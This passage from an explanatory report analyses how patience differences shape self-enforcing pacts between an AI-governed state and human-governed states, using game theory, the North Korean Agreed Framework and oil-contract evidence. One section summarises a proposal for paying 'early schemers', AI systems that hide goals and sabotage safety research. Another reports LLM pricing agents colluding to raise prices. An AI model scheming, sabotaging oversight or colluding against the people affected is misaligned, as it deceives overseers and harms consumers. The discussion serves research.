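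Watson found that the two types separate quickly in the best equilibria. But the partners may want to change the plan after learning about each other, and Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, analysed an equilibrium that passes a strict test of whether the plan would withstand this. The partners still start small, but the types separate more slowly. A state that keeps reopening the timetable may therefore take longer to learn its partner's type.

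An early concession can also reassure the recipient that the state making it doesn't plan to cheat. Watson mentions that a country may show its willingness to keep a treaty by conceding something on an unrelated issue. In the missile example, a state that planned to cheat a trusting neighbour would gain 4, because it would get 5 once instead of 1, so it would never give away more than 4 to win that trust. The AI-governed state gains 40 from lasting restraint, so it could give away slightly more than 4 to prove that it wasn't planning to cheat.

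This could persuade a neighbour with a discount factor of 0.6, which declines to cooperate only because it doubts its partner, but not one with a factor of 0.4.

### Escrow and bonds

Paying after each round protects the AI-governed state, but the impatient state then has to trust that it will be paid. If the impatient state expects to receive only half of the promised payments, the AI-governed state has to promise 0.8 instead of 0.4. If it expects to receive fewer than two in nine, even the maximum promise of 1.8 is not enough.

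The states could solve this with escrow, in which a third party holds the money and releases it as the neighbour complies. A deposit of 8 that earned 5.3 per cent per round could pay out 0.4 after every round indefinitely. The AI-governed state would hand over everything at the start, as with a single large payment, but its neighbour would receive each instalment only if it complied.

The fund should not have a known last payment. The severely impatient neighbour would break the cap in the round after that payment, so the AI-governed state would gain by breaking it one round earlier. The neighbour could foresee this, and the agreement would unravel back to the first round. The states also need a third party that both trust and neither can intimidate, which may be hard to find when they have no common ruler.

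A bond puts the impatient side's money at risk instead. Suppose the neighbour deposits 0.67 at the start of each round and gets it back once inspectors confirm that it has kept to the cap. It would forfeit the deposit if it breached the cap, which cancels the 0.67 advantage of a breach over restraint. The neighbour would willingly make the deposit, because a working cap is worth 5 to it and no cap is worth only 1.67. The AI-governed state would not have to pay anything.

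The neighbour has to get the bond back quickly. A bond held without interest for as long as the agreement lasted would deter nothing, because a state that never expects to get its money back loses nothing by forfeiting it. The forfeited money also shouldn't go to the AI-governed state, which would then have a motive to report breaches that never happened.

The impatient side may not be able to afford a bond. A government that is impatient because it is short of money will find it hard to leave even a small sum with somebody else. It may also hold out for payments after each round, because they would give it 3.4 per round and a bond gives it only 3.

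### When the patient side is the one being paid

Some proposals for dealing with AI systems reverse these roles. A person or company would pay an AI system, which might be patient enough to wait a long time for its reward.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concerns AI systems that are too weak to take control but secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. An AI company would offer to pay such a system for helping to make later systems safe. The system might reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging research or point out security flaws. The company would pay by donating money to a foundation whose trustees act for the system, because an AI system can't own property or sue for it.

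Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable and investigators had better tools. They could then examine the records and decide whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research explains that this won't work if the system strongly prefers to use its resources now, for example because it discounts the future heavily.

A recipient with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would accept a ten-year delay if the payment were about 1.7 times as large. With a discount factor of 0.4, the payment would have to be more than 9,500 times as large. Late judgement is therefore feasible with a patient AI system, but not with a government that expects to fall within a year.

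Bird and Frug find similar results for an impatient manager with a more patient worker. If the manager can see the tasks arrive, the worker at first gets no reward, later works and gets rewards, and finally gets rewards without doing more tasks. The worker accepts this because later rewards are worth almost as much to it as early ones.

The main obstacle in Redwood Research's proposal is trust, because the AI system might doubt that people would ever pay it. A larger offer can compensate for some doubt, but not if it is too large to be believed. The proposal therefore recommends paying immediately whenever a system can show at once that its behaviour has improved, partly to build a record of kept promises. Escrow would also help, but the payer would have to give up the money now, which an impatient payer especially wants to avoid.

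The proposed deals would be between a company and its own AI system, which the company can retrain or switch off. A human-governed state seeking restraint from an AI-governed neighbour would have much less control over it. The state could still offer rewards that would come decades later, provided the neighbour expected its own goals to stay the same and believed that a future government would keep the promise.

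### Oil for a nuclear freeze

The United States and North Korea tried staged payment for restraint in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its known plutonium programme, which included a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors to be built, the first by a target date of 2003. Until that reactor was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would supply the reactors and the oil.

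The oil was a regular payment for as long as the freeze lasted. The reactors, estimated to cost $4.6 billion, were a much larger reward that would come at the end. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea had to comply fully with international inspections before receiving the reactors' key nuclear components. It also had to let its used fuel leave the country as those components arrived, and dismantle the frozen sites before the second reactor was complete.

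People disagreed at the time about which side was giving first. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* described the deal as mostly "front loaded" in North Korea's favour. Gallucci (1995), the American negotiator, argued in *Prepared Testimony of Ambassador At-Large Robert L. Gallucci* that North Korea had to perform first, so the United States would still be ahead if the deal broke down before the reactors were finished. North Korea did get oil early, but most of what it was promised was due late in the deal.

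The first 50,000 tons of oil arrived in January 1995, three months after the signing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, shows how later deliveries went:

| Delivery year | Oil delivered (tons) | When the year's delivery was complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | October 1995 |
| 1996 | 500,000 | October 1996, on time |
| 1997 | 500,327 | January 1998, three months late |
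| 1998 | 499,910 | February 1999, four months late |

KEDO was late because it kept running out of money. It relied on contributions that national legislatures had to approve, and other countries gave less than the United States had hoped. The US government had expected to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), its payments rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002. Japan had provided a $19 million fund as security for loans, which helped KEDO keep buying oil, but nobody had set aside enough money in advance to guarantee the deliveries.

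At a July 1998 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published as *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), Senator Craig Thomas said that North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium plant because KEDO had fallen behind. KEDO's director said North Korea was also complaining about American sanctions and the pace of work on the reactors. In February 1999 KEDO gave North Korea its first provisional delivery schedule.

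North Korea could also have resumed production quickly. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that it could be producing plutonium again within weeks if the United States failed to pay (Carnegie Endowment, 1998). Such a freeze leaves the temptation in place, so the payments have to continue. The planned dismantling would have reduced the temptation permanently, but the deal never reached that stage.

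The reactors fell far behind schedule. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the first reactor could not have started before 2008. In October 2002, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. According to KEDO, its board decided in November to stop oil deliveries, starting in December. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen sites, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. It declared its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in 2006.

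By the end of 2002, the United States had paid KEDO about $400 million, but this didn't preserve the freeze once deliveries stopped. The theory predicts this, since past payments don't change what a state can gain from a breach. But North Korea may instead have been determined to get a bomb all along, or may have been responding to what it saw as American hostility, including President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

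The enrichment dispute also shows that a payment covers only the restraint it is tied to. The Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework* pointed out that the framework itself did not cover enrichment, although North Korea had accepted a related limit in its agreement with KEDO. At the 1998 hearing, Gallucci readily accepted that there could be hidden sites. The payers could check the frozen plutonium sites, where the freeze lasted eight years, but they had much less power to deter work they couldn't see.

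Gallucci's prediction that the United States would still be ahead was partly right. The agreement collapsed before North Korea received a reactor. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* says that North Korea then had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium, although the CIA believed North Korea had failed to account for enough plutonium for one or two bombs. But the advantage did not last. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that North Korea had enough material for four to six weapons in 2008 and about 45 in 2020, with high uncertainty.

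The Berggruen Institute's article blames the Bush administration for ending the agreement instead of correcting its faults. John Bolton, a senior official who opposed the agreement, later called the enrichment evidence "the hammer I had been looking for". A state that is to be paid over many years therefore has to consider whether a later government of the paying state will want to continue the payments. An AI-governed state with stable goals might be a more reliable payer, and an escrow fund would make any payer more reliable.

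The Agreed Framework shows how the timing of payments can matter, but not how patient either side was. If North Korea valued the reactors at their full cost and expected them in nine years, the reactors would have been worth $2.9 billion to it at the signing with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, but only $1.2 million with a factor of 0.4. A severely impatient government would have cared far more about a single year's oil, which cost $67 million in 1996. North Korea's complaints about slow work on the reactors might suggest that it was fairly patient, but they could also have been a bargaining tactic. How patient the United States was is also unclear, because its government changed in 2001 and Congress had to approve the money each year.

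## What happens to such a bargain over many rounds?

Terms that suit both states when they sign may not suit them thirty rounds later. The prospect of future benefits deters cheating, which is a reason to delay benefits to a state that might cheat. But an impatient state values early benefits most, so there is also reason to provide its benefits early.

### Why rewards move towards the side that could cheat

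*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) models a principal, such as a lender or employer, and an agent, such as a borrower or worker. Either party can walk away between rounds, but only the agent can break the current round's terms. Both have the same discount factor, which is low enough that the agent's temptation to break them matters.

Suppose a lender advances equipment worth L each round, and the borrower uses it to produce 10√L. The borrower can repay, or keep everything and never get another loan. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.4. The table compares two plans that start with the same loan.

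| | Steady plan, every round | Back-loaded plan, first round | Back-loaded plan, every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Output | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Repayment | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Borrower keeps | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| Lender gains | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Both plans are worth 20 to the borrower at the start, and under either one it never gains by keeping the output instead of repaying. But the steady plan is worth only 6.7 to the lender, while the back-loaded one is worth 12. The better terms promised from the second round make the borrower willing to repay 16 in the first and make it safe to lend 16 later.

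The same reasoning works at any date. As long as the lender still expects future gains, it can promise some of them to the borrower, who then has more to lose by cheating. The lender can ask for more today in return, and both come out ahead. They can keep making such improvements until the lender has no future gains left to promise. Ray proved that every efficient self-enforcing agreement in this model reaches, after a finite number of rounds, the continuation that is best for the agent. (An agreement is efficient here if no other self-enforcing agreement would be better for one side without being worse for the other.)

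If money is worth the same to both sides, the final terms are also constant and don't depend on who had more bargaining power at the start. A strong lender gets only a longer or more profitable early phase. In Ray's version with workers, junior staff feel overworked for their pay, and senior staff feel underworked even though they work longer hours.

The lender ends up with nothing to gain from continuing, so it might prefer to drop the old borrower and start again with a new one. Ray answers that the lender won't gain from this if other borrowers can see what it did, or if a replacement is expensive to find. The second reason applies even more strongly to neighbouring states, because they can't replace each other.

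### What a difference in patience changes

If the lender in the example has a discount factor of 0.95 and the borrower still has 0.4, the ranking of the two plans reverses. The borrower still values both at 20. The back-loaded plan is still worth 12 to the lender, but the steady one is now worth 80, because the lender cares about all the later rounds, in which the back-loaded plan gives it nothing.

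Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2020), in *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting*, give a formula for the cost of delay, which also arose in Bird and Frug's job contracts. The agent will give up at most δ_A x today for a promise of x in the next round, but the promise costs the principal δ_P x. The principal therefore loses

(δ_P − δ_A)x

on every such promise. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, a promise of 10 loses 2.5. With 0.95 and 0.4, it loses 5.5. The principal should still make the promise if it prevents enough cheating, but no longer wants to push every reward as far back as possible.

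In one model, a large supplier provides capital to a small firm that alone knows how productive it is. The supplier gives the firm too little capital when productivity is low. The shortfall depends on how many bad periods have passed since the last good one, and earlier history has no effect. Such shortfalls usually disappear in the long run if both sides are equally patient, but otherwise they keep recurring forever. Making the supplier extremely patient does not remove them unless the firm becomes extremely patient too, so an AI-governed state could not solve this problem through its own patience alone.

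Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, showed that the best long-term contracts with an impatient agent generically oscillate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent, even when outside conditions stay the same. Krasikov and colleagues describe this as Ray's model with unequal discounting. The oscillation arises because both sides have limited ability to commit, and it involves no private information.

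A version of the missile example shows how a swing can do better than a steady arrangement. Suppose the states cannot pay each other, and the only possible reward is an exemption, a round in which the human-governed state exceeds the cap and the AI-governed state does not. In the severe case (δ = 0.4), the human-governed state will restrain itself in a round only if it expects to average at least 4 from the next round onwards.

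The states could toss a fair coin before every round to decide whether there is an exemption. The human-governed state would then average 4 and the AI-governed state 1.5. They can do better with a rule that depends on the previous round:

- After an exemption, both states keep to the cap.
- After a round in which both kept to the cap, they toss a weighted coin that gives an exemption five times in eight.

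Before each toss, the human-governed state still expects to average 4, but the AI-governed state's average rises to 1.82. An exemption deters cheating only if it follows a round of restraint. With the fair coin, the human-governed state often gets two exemptions in a row, and the second doesn't deter cheating because no restraint came between them. Under the better rule, the human-governed state's expected average drops to 3.4 after each exemption and rises again once it has shown restraint.

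If the states can pay each other, they don't need these swings. A single payment of 1 at the start, followed by 0.4 after every round of restraint, would also give the human-governed state an average of 4 and leave its neighbour with 2.55. Swings are therefore most useful when benefits come in large pieces, such as a base or a fishing season. In *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting*, Chou, Itoh and Chen (2018) similarly found that the best contract may change over time when patience differs, but only under certain conditions.

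A treaty whose benefits swing between the two states would be hard to defend in public. In any one round, one state would seem to be exploiting the other, and a politician who wanted to leave the treaty could point to the worst round.

### Oil firms and their host governments

Oil companies face the lender's problem. They sink money into wells they cannot move, and the host government can then raise taxes or seize the field. Until the late 1960s, American, British and French companies could expect their own governments to intervene by force if that happened, as Britain and the United States did in Iran in 1953. Those three governments then became much less willing to do so.

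Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, used this change to test for back-loading. Their data covered 7,450 oil and gas fields that began production between 1960 and 1999. The fields were in 75 countries and were operated by 144 firms. For each field, they measured how many years it took to produce a fixed share of its lifetime output. They compared fields before and after the change, between countries with weak and strong institutions, and between firms from the three powers and firms from other rich countries.

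In countries with weak institutions, firms from the three powers began to delay production by two to four years. Firms from elsewhere, which had been less able to rely on military protection, already had similar delays. Host governments also received their taxes later, but their share of oil profits rose by 20 percentage points. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the United States stationed troops in some oil-producing countries, and both the delays and the government shares fell in those countries. These patterns fit the theory, in which a company without outside protection starts small and promises the government more later.

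The cost of the delay is less certain. In January 2026, Paltseva and colleagues put it at more than $1 billion a year in lost revenue per country. By March, Toews, Paltseva and Troya-Martínez (2026) had revised the figure down to a quarter of a billion dollars, and the governments' higher share largely offset that loss.

An earlier version, *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022), covered only the seven largest companies. It found that the delay was four to five years when a company was new to a country with weak institutions, and that it had faded after about 20 years. This matches the move in Ray's model from an early phase to a settled one. The paper also notes that previous laboratory and field experiments had found no back-loading even where it was possible.

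The delays are stronger evidence for the theory than the rise in government shares. In countries with weak institutions, the median government's share of profits rose from 7 per cent in 1960–67 to 66 per cent in 1974–80, but oil-producing countries were gaining bargaining power in these years, which could explain much of the rise. Bargaining power explains less easily why companies pumped more slowly, because a government that already takes most of the profit has less to gain by seizing the field.

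The study does not test the effect of different levels of patience. Its model gives the company and the government the same discount factor, and the researchers had no good data on the interest rates each country faced. They point out that a government in a hurry for revenue would press for faster production. If the host governments were impatient, the incentive to delay rewards was therefore even stronger than the measured delays suggest.

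### Would the patient side end up owning everything?

If an impatient state keeps borrowing from a patient one, its debts may grow until the patient state owns nearly everything. Kochov and Song recount that the economist Frank Ramsey made a similar conjecture about households in a competitive economy, arguing that the most patient would eventually hold all the capital, and that Robert Becker later confirmed it. In Becker's 1980 model, households cannot borrow against their future wages, so the impatient ones end up with no capital but still live on their wages.

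The reason is the interest rate. As in the loan between the two states, a household with a discount factor of 0.95 is content with about 5.3 per cent, while one with a factor of 0.7 wants 43 per cent. As long as the patient household's savings keep the rate near 5.3 per cent, the impatient one prefers to spend now and have less later. Under the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, it would plan to spend 26 per cent less every year, though its wages limit how far its spending can fall.

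The result assumes that discount factors never change, that everyone can trade at the same interest rate and that borrowers repay what they owe. The last assumption fails for two states without a common ruler. In the missile example, the mildly impatient state (δ = 0.7) will repay at most 0.8 per round out of its payoff of 3. Its ability to walk away protects it much as the borrowing limit protects Becker's households. The patient state could end up with a permanent claim on about a quarter of its neighbour's income from restraint, rather than all of it.

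This protection covers only what the impatient state still controls. If it has paid with shares in foreign companies, or with an island that the other side now garrisons, it can't get them back by refusing to pay. A patient state that worried about default would have good reason to ask for such assets instead of repayments over time, and the long-run outcome would then be closer to Ramsey's.

### After the early gains are gone

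In the earlier example of an advance and its repayment, a human-governed state that repays the full 0.8 per round gains nothing by continuing. The table shows how much could change before the state would break the cap, at different levels of repayment.

| Repayment per round | Highest temptation payoff at which restraint holds (normally 5) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds (normally 0.7) |
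|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 |

At a repayment of 0.8, any bad news would be enough to make the human government break the bargain. A border incident might make extra missiles slightly more valuable for a year, or a poor harvest might make the government slightly less likely to survive.

A lender that expects such shocks should ask for less. Suppose that in each round there is a 10 per cent chance that the temptation payoff rises to 5.5. If the human-governed state repays 0.6 each round, it would keep to the cap even when a shock comes, and the AI-governed state values those repayments at 11.4. If it has to repay 0.8, it would break the cap at the first shock. The AI-governed state would then lose both the cap and the remaining repayments, so it values the larger repayments at only 4.7.

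A change of government creates a different problem, because the new government inherits the repayments on an advance that the old one spent. In principle this should not matter, since the advance was already irrelevant to the old government's choice and the new one faces the same loss if the cap collapses. But the new government may offer to keep the cap and stop the repayments. Mutual restraint without repayments is still worth 60 to the AI-governed state, compared with 20 if there is no cap, so its threat to end the cap over an unpaid debt may not be believable unless it has other debtors who are watching.

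Ray discusses a similar objection. If the two sides bargain afresh in every round, with the same bargaining power each time, the terms must stay constant. An agreement that gives one state its benefits early and the other its benefits late therefore lasts only if neither government reopens it.

If later governments will reopen the bargain, the gains from trading over time can disappear entirely. Suppose that the human-governed state's discount factor is 0.7 only because its government has a 30 per cent chance of losing office in each round, and that every new government repudiates the debt. The AI-governed state then has to multiply its own factor of 0.95 by the 70 per cent chance that the debt survives. This gives 0.665, so it is slightly less patient than the human-governed state when valuing repayments. Repayments of 0.8 per round would cost the human government 1.87 in present value but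 be worth only 1.59 to the AI-governed state, so no advance could suit both.

If half of the new governments honoured the debt, the repayments would be worth 3.4, far less than the 15.2 calculated earlier but enough to leave some room for a deal. The lender therefore needs to know why its neighbour is impatient. A stable government that prefers early benefits is a much better borrower than one that expects to fall, even if both have a discount factor of 0.7.

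The AI-governed state could reduce the danger by holding back part of the advance and paying it in instalments, each after a round of restraint. Each new government would then have something of its own to lose, and none would inherit only the burdens of the bargain. Delaying these payments would give up some of the gain from paying early.

### Governments that put off restraint

The calculations so far use a constant discount factor δ, but many people give extra weight to the present, as on the hyperbolic curve described earlier. Economists often model this present bias by multiplying payoffs in later rounds by an extra factor β, between 0 and 1, so that their weights become βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on.

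Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, calculated an effective discount factor for such players:

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

This is the ordinary discount factor that would give the same total weight to the future. If δ and β are both 0.7, it is 0.62. The human-governed state would then keep to an equal cap, which requires a factor of at least 0.5, but would not repay 0.6 per round, which requires at least 0.65. If β fell below about 0.43, the state would break the equal cap too.

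With β = δ = 0.7, a government would expect to make repayments of 0.6 starting next round, but would prefer to cheat when the first one came due. The lender could not foresee this from the government's promises or its honest forecasts.

A government's choices about distant costs could also mislead the lender. A government with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7 looks patient when it compares costs 20 and 21 years away, but its effective discount factor is only 2/3. Chade and colleagues proved that it can sustain no more cooperation than an unbiased player with a discount factor of 2/3, and sometimes less. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, more present bias may narrow the range of agreements that players can keep, but never widens it.

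They also found that punishments that leave no conflict between a player's present and future wishes can support any arrangement that is stable under present bias. If every breach, early or late, leads to the worst credible punishment, a government willing to comply today has no reason to plan a breach for later. So a treaty with a present-biased state should not go easier on late breaches than on early ones.

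An AI-governed state might also be present-biased, since GPT-4o's choices over money followed a similar curve. But if the state's long-run discount factor were 0.95, its present-bias factor β would have to fall to about 0.05 before it broke an equal cap.

### When success or hardship changes patience

A state's patience may also depend on how much it gets from the agreement. *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2022) studies players who start out identical but whose patience rises or falls with what they get in each round.

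If good outcomes make a player less patient, the efficient pattern in a prisoner's dilemma can be for the players to take turns getting the larger payoff. The player who does well in one round becomes less patient than the other, so it makes sense to give the other more later, which then reverses their positions. In the long run, the two sides share the benefits fairly evenly, and neither comes close to wanting to leave.

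If good outcomes make a player more patient, small differences between the players grow. The player who is ahead becomes more willing to wait, so an efficient agreement must give it still more in the future, while the other falls further behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player who is behind eventually gets less than its security level, and the agreement fails however patient the players are. The only efficient outcome that two such players can sustain is for both to cooperate in every round, because then neither gets ahead.

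Economists disagree about which case is more realistic. Irving Fisher argued that present needs weigh more heavily on the poor, which would make hardship a cause of impatience. Later growth theorists usually assumed the opposite, partly because it gives their models a stable distribution of wealth. Kochov and Song don't think theory can settle the matter. In their model, an outcome affects patience only briefly, whereas a state's poverty can last for decades.

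An AI-governed state and a human-governed one would start with a gap already between them. If Fisher was right, a bargain that gives the impatient state its benefits early could later make that state too impatient to comply. A state that repays 0.8 keeps 2.2 per round and needs a discount factor of at least 0.7 to keep complying. If living on 2.2 instead of 3 lowered its factor to 0.65, it would break a cap that both sides had thought safe when they signed. If it repaid only 0.4, it would keep 2.6 and would still comply at 0.65.

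## Are impatient states the weak link in a pact with many members?

Most examples so far have involved one AI-governed state and one human-governed neighbour. Pacts to limit weapons, fishing or dangerous research usually need more members, and some will be much less patient than others. Whether the least patient member decides the outcome depends on how much damage a single breach does and whether the members can adjust who gets what.

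### Pacts that one breach can destroy

Suppose several states share a low-lying island, and each maintains the sea wall along its own coast. Floods come in at the lowest point, so the worst wall determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this kind of benefit a weakest-link public good. If xᵢ is the contribution of member i, the amount available to everyone is

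X = min xᵢ,

the smallest contribution that any member makes. With an ordinary public good, contributions add up. With a best-shot good, only the largest one counts, as when several countries search for the same vaccine.

A state that neglects its sea wall floods itself too, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer concluded that people provide weakest-link goods more adequately than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods less adequately. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

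But an impatient state may still neglect its wall if the flood would come much later. Suppose a round of maintenance costs 1, and skipping it causes a flood some rounds later that costs each state 4.

| δ | Value today of the flood damage, if it comes after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Longest delay at which the state still maintains its wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.80 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 27 rounds |
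| 0.7 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1 round |

If floods take two rounds to arrive, a single severely impatient state (δ = 0.4) leaves the whole island unprotected. The others then have no reason to maintain their own walls, however patient they are. A ban on experiments that could start a pandemic would have the same weakness, since one laboratory accident could harm everyone years after the work began.

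A fishing pact can survive some breaches. Suppose ten states share a sea. A state that limits its fleet gives up 1 per round and adds 0.3 to the catch of every state, including itself. If all ten limit their fleets, each gets 2 more than it would without a pact. If two never limit their fleets, the other eight still get 1.4 more.

If the restraining states would all stop after a breach by one of their number, the patience that each of them needs depends on how many they are:

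| States that restrain themselves | Gain to each of them per round | Lowest discount factor at which they continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.78 |

The least patient state therefore doesn't decide the outcome by itself, but each state that drops out makes restraint less attractive to the rest.

### Adding up the minimum shares

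A price-fixing cartel is fragile for another reason. Each member could take the whole market for a round by cheating, so it needs at least a share of 1 − δ of the gains to keep cooperating. With more members, these minimum shares soon add up to more than the total gains.

| Members | Sum of minimum shares | Can the pact hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.95, one at 0.4 | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 | Yes |
| One at 0.95, two at 0.4 | 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 | No |
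| One at 0.95, three at 0.7 | 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 | Yes |
| One at 0.95, four at 0.7 | 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 | No |

One AI-governed state can therefore keep a pact going with one severely impatient state but not with two. Two severely impatient states need 120 per cent of the gains between them, so even a perfectly patient partner could not keep the pact going. Nineteen AI-governed states would need only 95 per cent between them.

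These limits assume that a state that cheats can take the pact's total gain for that round. In a missile pact among several neighbours, a cheating state would probably gain less. If it gained only half of the total, each state's minimum share would halve, and one AI-governed state could maintain a pact with three severely impatient ones.

Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, proved the general rule for this kind of competition. A pact among n firms is possible if and only if their average discount factor exceeds

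(n − 1)/n.

This is the same test as adding up the minimum shares. If the n values of 1 − δ total less than 1, the discount factors total more than n − 1. The average discount factor must therefore be above 0.67 for three members, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five.

The average matters because the firms can divide the market however they like. A patient firm needs only a small share to cooperate, so it can give up part of its share to an impatient one. If every member had to take an equal share, 1/n, each one's discount factor would have to reach (n − 1)/n, and the least patient member would decide the outcome. For four states, that threshold is 0.75. One state at 0.95 and three at 0.7 average 0.76, so they can keep a pact with unequal shares, but equal shares would fail because 0.7 is below the threshold.

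If the average is too low, changing the shares over time does not help. With one state at 0.95 and two at 0.4, the members need 125 per cent of the gains in each round. They could agree to make up the missing 25 per cent later, but the next round would be just as short and they would also be owed interest, so the promises would have to grow without limit. Making the pact less ambitious does not help either, because a lower cartel price reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion. Obara and Zincenko found one exception, which is when firms have limited capacity and a cheat can't serve the whole market. Those firms may be able to keep a moderately high price when they could not keep the highest one.

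According to Obara and Zincenko, the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market in the long run. For example, firms with discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 need at least 5, 10 and 60 per cent of the market respectively. The most patient firm eventually takes the remaining 25 per cent, so the final shares are 30, 10 and 60 per cent. The middle firm does worst because it needs less than the most impatient firm and is less willing to wait than the most patient one.

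### A patient leader may take its benefits first

The impatient members don't always get the early benefits. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) studies a cartel led by its most patient firm. If the other firms have more influence over the terms, they take the whole market at first, as in the trades over time described earlier. If the leader can dictate the terms and there are at least three firms, the leader takes the whole market at first, at a price that starts low and rises.

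For a leader with a discount factor of 0.95 and three followers with 0.7, Ortner's formulas give a first phase of five rounds. The price starts at 17 per cent of its highest level and rises to 24, 34, 49 and 70 per cent. From the sixth round on, the price is at its highest, each follower gets 30 per cent of the market and the leader keeps 10. The followers comply in the first phase, when they sell nothing, because they expect their 30 per cent later. The price has to start low because a reward so far off would not stop them from undercutting a high price. The leader values the plan at 3.2, compared with 2 if it took its 10 per cent from the start.

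An AI-governed state with enough influence might similarly begin with a loose cap that mostly benefits itself, then tighten it while giving the other members more. Several real cartels followed a similar course. Ortner cites a history of the vitamin cartels in which the largest producers of beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin gradually gave up market share to smaller firms to bring them in and keep them from cheating. The smaller firms may have been at least as patient as the larger ones, so these cases are only indirect evidence.

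### What happens when members cannot adjust their shares

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, modelled two sellers that cannot compensate each other, so both must pass the same patience threshold. They tested this with pricing agents based on an open DeepSeek reasoning model, setting each agent's discount factor in its written instructions and running each pairing ten times.

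| Agents | Average price | Compared with the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (0.95) | $1.80 | 22% higher |
| One patient, one ignoring the future (0) | $1.62 | 10% higher |
| Both ignoring the future | $1.47 | about the same |

In the simple model, cooperation collapses completely if one agent ignores the future. In the experiment, prices still rose above the competitive level by almost half as much as they did with two patient agents. This is probably because a seller in this market keeps some of its customers when it charges slightly more than its rival. If the patient agent keeps its price up, even an agent that ignores the future does best by raising its own price a little. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient agent about $1.60, so the patient agent sold less.

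A member with poor information can also be a weak link. In the Keppo model, a state's threshold rises if its partner may fail to notice a breach. With the missile payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the partner notices only half the time. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the pair's prices were only 7 per cent above the competitive level, although both were patient.

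Larger groups can fail even if every member is patient. In the same study, three patient agents kept prices 36 per cent above the two-seller competitive level, but four managed only 11 per cent and five only 3 per cent. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) found a similar decline among people. Its payoffs kept the discount factor needed for cooperation the same for every group size, yet cooperation fell from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine.

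They attribute the decline to doubt about whether the others will cooperate. If each player has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of a player's partners cooperate is 90 per cent in a pair but only 43 per cent in a group of nine. A large pact may therefore break down before any member's impatience becomes a problem.

### When members can comply in part

States may also be able to partly keep a limit. In Haag and Lagunoff's *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation* (2002), each member chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and keeps to it in every round. It has to treat all the others alike, and its payoff is the sum of what it gets from a prisoner's dilemma with each of them. If anyone falls below its agreed level, all cooperation ends. Haag and Lagunoff then ask how high the average level can be.

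The missile payoffs fit this model. A state that cooperates at 80 per cent goes a fifth of the way from the cap to a full build-up, and the gains and losses change in proportion. Their formula for two members gives these highest levels:

| Discount factors | Less patient state | More patient state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 and 0.95 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.675 and 0.675 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
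| 0.2 and 0.6 | 27% | 51% | 39% |

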